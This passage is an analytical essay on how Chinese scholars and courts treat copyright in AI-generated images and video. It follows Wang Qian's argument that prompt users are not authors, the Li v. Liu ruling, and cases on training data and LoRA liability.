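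Wang replied in 再论人工智能生成的内容在著作权法中的定性, in the fourth 2023 issue of 政法论坛. The article's main addition was to define creation as using free will to decide a work's expressive elements directly, such as the words of a text or the lines and colours of a picture. Wang published a third article, 三论人工智能生成的内容在著作权法中的定性, in 法商研究 in 2024, after a Beijing court had protected a picture made from prompts. The article continued the argument against treating the user as the author.

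The definition builds on an article in the Copyright Law's implementing regulations, which describes creation as intellectual activity that "directly produces" a work. The article excludes organising another person's creation, giving advice and supplying materials.

### The art teacher

In June 2026 a company told Wang that its designers had made a series of posters with the image generator Midjourney. It said that a copyright registration might later fail, but that competitors might copy the posters if it did not register them. Wang answered in *AI根据提示词生成的内容，能否被认定为著作权法上的作品？* (2026), part of the advice column run by Shanghai's science association. He imagined an art teacher who asks thirty pupils to paint a portrait of a girl and gives them 500 characters of instructions. All the pupils follow the instructions, yet every portrait looks different. Wang argued that the teacher is not the author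 of the portraits, because the instructions set only the subject and direction, and each pupil decided what the girl would look like.

Wang thinks a prompt works the same way. If a user enters the same prompt into ten models of similar ability, the pictures will differ markedly, because each model's algorithm and training determine the details. In the interview with The Paper, he also applied the idea–expression distinction and classed prompts as ideas.

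Wang does not think more prompting makes the user an author, just as a teacher who keeps asking for corrections to a portrait hasn't painted it. He regards each new generation as another unpredictable event. His example is *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which an American artist made in 2022 through hundreds of rounds of prompting. The picture won an art prize, but the US Copyright Office refused to treat it as human authorship. Wang adds that professional artists rarely work this way. They usually use an AI picture as raw material and finish it by hand or in image software, where they can foresee the effect of each step.

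The analogy shows that detailed instructions do not make someone an author. But the teacher's claim also fails because the pupils are authors themselves, whereas an AI system has no competing claim. Wang's position implies that some pictures have no author, which he accepts.

The comparison of ten models is less convincing, since a user normally works with one. In a Shanghai case, an art company used six Midjourney prompts that combined Art Nouveau, a particular painter's style, deep-sea creatures and mirror symmetry. 정호선 (2026), in *공들인 프롬프트, 회사 권리가 될 수 있는가*, reports that the defendants entered the same prompts into Midjourney and got very similar pictures. That suggests prompts can determine more of the result than Wang allows, at least within one system.

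The company sued over the prompts rather than the pictures, and on 6 November 2025 the Huangpu District People's Court rejected the claim. It found that the prompts merely listed conventional artistic elements and gave abstract directions, a finding close to Wang's view that prompts are ideas. But the court accepted that a prompt with a narrative structure or unusual language could itself be a work. Copyright in such a prompt would not automatically extend to the picture.

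Wang's reasoning has also changed. In 2017 he argued that the output was fixed in advance, and he now argues that the user cannot predict it. The two arguments are compatible because under both, no person chooses the expression. But the newer argument depends on how much control users have, which can change with the software.

### Li v. Liu

The Beijing Internet Court took the opposite view of prompts on 27 November 2023, in case (2023) 京0491民初11279号. Li had used the image model Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it on social media. Liu removed the watermark and published the picture elsewhere.

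The court first noted that the picture looked no different from an ordinary photograph or painting. It then considered how Li had made the picture. 陳's *以中國大陸地區AIGC第一案為視角談人工智能及其生成物的著作權法問題* lists the choices the court counted: how to present the figure, which prompts to use and in what order, which parameters to set, and which picture to keep. The court held that these choices and adjustments reflected Li's aesthetic judgement, though it acknowledged that Li had not drawn the lines or told the model exactly how to draw them.

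The AI model could not be an author, because Chinese law limits authorship to people, companies and other organisations. The court therefore treated the model as a tool and Li as the author, and held that Li's intellectual input had "directly produced" the picture. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan. 陳 reads the ruling as requiring only minimal intellectual input, which a user could probably show by adjusting the output.

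Wang and the court both require a human author, consider the process and use the phrase "directly produced". They disagree about whether prompts, parameters and a final choice amount to deciding the expression. Under Wang's approach, choosing one picture from many does not make the user its author, just as accepting an article does not make a journal editor its author.

### Photography and the "will" theory

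The critics' best argument is the comparison with photography. The law protects a photograph for the choices behind it, even though the photographer draws nothing, may not know who is about to walk into the frame, and may take 200 shots to get one good one. Jiang Ge (2024), in *论人工智能生成内容的可版权性*, concludes that a large contribution by the tool does not imply a small one by the person, and that courts should therefore ask what the user contributed rather than count what the user left to the machine. Jiang also argues that the randomness in AI output occurs only within limits the user has set.

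Li Yang and Xing Hetong argue in *论人工智能生成内容在著作权法中的定性* (2024) that the originality lies in the user's selection and arrangement of prompts. They want courts to judge only the final image, as they say courts do with photographs, and to use the prompts as supporting evidence. This would be simpler than reconstructing the whole process, but, as with other result-based tests, the image alone cannot show who made the choices in it.

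Wang's test offers a way to distinguish AI generation from photography. A photographer who moves two steps to the left sees the change in the viewfinder at once, whereas a user who asks a model for the same change leaves it to redraw the scene, and other details may change too. The article *驳人工智能"创作工具说"* (2024) similarly argues that an AI system is not a "tool" in the copyright sense, because neither its designer nor its user can predict the final result.

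This answer will weaken as users gain finer control. Someone who supplies a sketch, fixes the figure's pose and then regenerates only one sleeve has decided much of the picture. Wang's test, applied consistently, should protect the features that person chose.

Li Yang and Tu Teng (2024), in *论人工智能生成内容的可版权性标准*, attack the theory behind the test, which they call the "will" theory. They argue that no author's free will completely determines, foresees and controls the expression in any work. A painter who flings paint at a canvas, for example, does not choose where every drop lands. Li and Tu say that the theory confuses the intention to make a certain kind of thing, such as a painting, with the intention to convey a particular meaning.

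Their objection defeats a demand for complete control, but Wang asks only for a "decisive influence" on the final content. The painter's arm moves the paint, so there is at least a direct physical link between the painter and the work. But because Wang accepts less than complete control, he needs to say how much is enough, and "decisive" does not specify that. This seems to be the weakest part of his theory.

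Li and Tu also object to treating the user as an assistant under the implementing regulations. The rule concerns people who help someone else create a work, so applying it to a user would imply that the AI system is the creator. Wang can avoid this problem by relying only on the requirement that a person directly produce the work.

Wang Xiao (2024) also supports Wang Qian's conclusion, but rejects free will as the starting point. Instead, *AI生成内容场景下自然人作者身份认定的对应关系理论* requires a one-to-one correspondence between what a person does and what results, which random factors do not break. AI users still generally fail this test. The exception is users who make a collage of AI output, and they own only what reflects their arrangement.

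Both sides also appeal to the purpose of copyright. Wang cites the first copyright statute, Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710, which aimed to encourage learned people to write useful books. Li and Xing reply that protecting AI pictures would not create so many rights that people couldn't use anything, and that AI pictures lack the authenticity to threaten human art in the long term. Wan Yong and Li Yalan are closer to Wang in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* (2026). They think copyright law should let the AI industry operate normally but need not give it an extra incentive, which could discourage individual creators. They add that a long and complicated prompt does not by itself establish originality. None of these scholars supports these predictions with evidence of how artists or companies respond to protection.

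### Are the courts turning towards refusal?

Wang said in April 2026 that early judgments had protected AI-generated content but recent ones had moved towards refusing protection. He thought some courts had pursued novelty and attention when they should have been cautious, and he supported this with his count of "one and a half" new kinds of work. In the June column he counted nine cases so far, and said the courts had changed direction at the fifth and refused protection in the last four. The count is unclear, because if the refusals began with the fifth case, there should be five of them. Li v. Liu is the only case he identified.

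Courts have ruled both ways. In 2025 a court in Changshu, near Shanghai, protected a picture of a heart made with Midjourney and edited in Photoshop, but not a physical installation based on the same idea. A court in nearby Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the user could not reproduce them or provide original records of how they were made. The Beijing Internet Court also rejected a claim in 2025 when the user offered only a later simulation of the process. In *生成式人工智能生成品的著作权规制问题研究*, 冯瑞琳 and 王子岩 (2025) found no uniform approach among courts in different places.

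The two refusals fit Wang's account of the results better than his account of the principle. Both courts faulted the evidence, so a user with good records of prompts and revisions could still win. Wang would refuse protection to a user who only wrote prompts, however good the records were. The trend he describes may therefore partly reflect stricter demands for proof.

In 2026, the Jiang'an District People's Court in Wuhan held a company liable for reposting another company's 47-episode drama, which had been made with the help of AI, according to *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026). The drama lasted about an hour, and the defendant reposted all of it the day after release, with a new title and advertisements. Because the defendant took the whole series, the result is consistent both with protecting the AI footage and with protecting only the human work of putting it together, so the judgment does not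 settle the matter either.

### What the Supreme People's Court left open

The copyright interpretation in force since 1 September 2026 does not help resolve the dispute. It adds rules on publication and reprinting and limits how people may reuse pictures they make of art in public places, as 新京报's *9月1日起施行 最高法发布著作权民事纠纷司法解释修改决定* (2026) sets out. None of these rules changes the definition of a work or of an author.

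On 7 September the court issued a separate set of Opinions on disputes involving AI, which deliberately left the question open. Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, told reporters that views on copyright in AI-generated content differed greatly (孟亚旭 2026, *最高法发布重要《意见》*). He said the court would keep studying cases and try to build a consensus.

According to an accompanying commentary by court officials, which 安然然 (2026) describes in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, a work must be created by a human, be original and have some form of expression. Wang would agree with all three requirements, but so would the judges in Li v. Liu. The commentary also says that no country has yet made a rule on whether copyright covers AI-generated content. That is true only of rules written for generative AI, since Britain created a category of "computer-generated" works in 1988.

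The court did answer a similar question for patents, saying that a person who uses AI to make an invention is the inventor if they made a creative contribution to its substantive features. This rule resembles Wang's emphasis on the human contribution, but it does not show how the court would treat prompts, because patents protect technical solutions and copyright protects expression.

### Paper Kite

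Wang's position still allows for AI in creative work. In his October 2026 column, he answered a company making a short film from a human script and storyboard but with mostly AI images. The company feared that competitors could take its clips, and that a court might deny protection to the whole film because AI had done too much.

Wang used the short film 纸风筝 (*Paper Kite*) as his example. Its makers wrote the story and then a shot-by-shot script, which they turned into prompts for a video generator. The generator could produce only about 15 seconds at a time, and the results often did not suit the story. The makers revised the prompts, generated many clips, kept a few and joined them in the order the plot required. They generated more than ten times the footage they used in the finished film, which lasts two or three minutes.

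Wang considers the film a compilation work, like an issue of an academic journal. Posting the whole film without permission infringes the copyright in the compilation, but taking a second or two does not, because the clip itself is not original.

Copyright protects the script separately. In April, Wang gave the example of a novelist who turns a novel into a video with one click. The video is not a new work, but distributing it without permission may infringe the copyright in the novel, because the video conveys the novel's plot. By the same reasoning, a longer extract from *Paper Kite* might infringe the copyright in the script even if every image in it was free to use.

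This is a workable compromise for films that people copy whole, but it would offer little protection to the company that wrote to Wang. A competitor could use the company's most striking shot in an advertisement, as long as the shot did not reproduce anything a person had created. The same would apply to the Midjourney posters, unless the designers had added enough of their own work. Under Wang's theory, companies therefore have a reason to draw characters and edit images themselves, and to keep records of that work.

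### Does AI only imitate?

Wang also said in April 2026 that AI essentially imitates existing human creations and extends their patterns in form, without real understanding, thought or feeling. This is hard to maintain as a general claim about what AI can produce. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026). A system that only recombined known answers could not have done this.

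The result does not show that AI has feelings, and whether AI understands mathematics is a separate question. It also does not defeat Wang's legal argument, which depends on whether a person decided the expression. If an AI system writes a brilliant new proof on its own, the proof still has no human author. Copyright would not cover the mathematical result anyway, since it protects only the way someone writes a proof.

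Wang would do better to drop the claim about imitation. He would probably lose a factual dispute over it, and his argument from incentives doesn't depend on it. He said himself that if machines became so capable that people no longer needed to create, intellectual property law would lose its reason to exist.

### Training data and infringing output

Content that is not a work can still infringe someone else's copyright. Wang gives the example of a user who feeds a well-known painter's picture into an AI system to make a video. The user gets no copyright in the video, but distributing it may infringe the painter's copyright.

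He is less clear about who else should be liable. On 3 June 2026 he gave a talk in Shanghai on whether developers should be liable for infringing output, based on the principle that responsibility should match rights. 江庆龄 (2026), in *这场主题沙龙上，他们热议AI治理与科技工作者权益保障*, reports that he proposed a way to decide such cases but does not say what it was. His theory of authorship does not settle the question, because a user who types "Ultraman" does not decide the lines of the picture but may know whose character it will show.

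The Supreme People's Court's Opinions also link liability to control. Judges are to consider each party's role in generating the content, who supplied the training data, what precautions the parties took and how much they earned. A copyright holder who sues a developer must first show that the system generated content substantially similar to the protected work. A developer who denies infringement must then produce evidence about the training data and how the model works, which outsiders can rarely access.

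The Opinions also leave open whether training itself infringes copyright. Supporters of free use compare training to human learning and point to the cost of finding millions of copyright holders. Opponents reply that models can reproduce the works or compete with them, and that the exceptions in the Copyright Law do not mention training. According to the introduction to his interview, Wang has studied the legal limits on training data, but the interview does not set out his position. His usual preference for existing rules could support either side, through a strict reading of the exceptions or a narrow definition of copying.

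Courts have diverged, as 蔡敬 and 邱洁心 (2026) explain in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website directly liable for generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, even though the website used another company's model. The court awarded 10,000 yuan and did not rule on training. In September the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on a platform where users had trained a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an image model a particular character or style. It held the platform liable for assisting infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan, but said that training could be fair use if it did not aim to reproduce the original expression or harm the copyright holder.

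The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court reasoned differently on 29 April 2026. A user had trained two LoRAs on more than twenty pictures of Medusa, a character from the series 斗破苍穹, and sold them. The court held that using the pictures for training infringed the reproduction right only once a LoRA generated a substantially similar picture, because until then nobody could perceive the work through it. It held the user liable but not the platform, because the platform had reviewed models before publication and acted on complaints. In all three cases, users or the copyright holder's tests had produced recognisable characters that a judge could compare with the originals. 蔡敬 and 邱洁心 note that the cases do not show how a court would treat a developer that trained a model on lawfully obtained works if the model's output resembled none of them.
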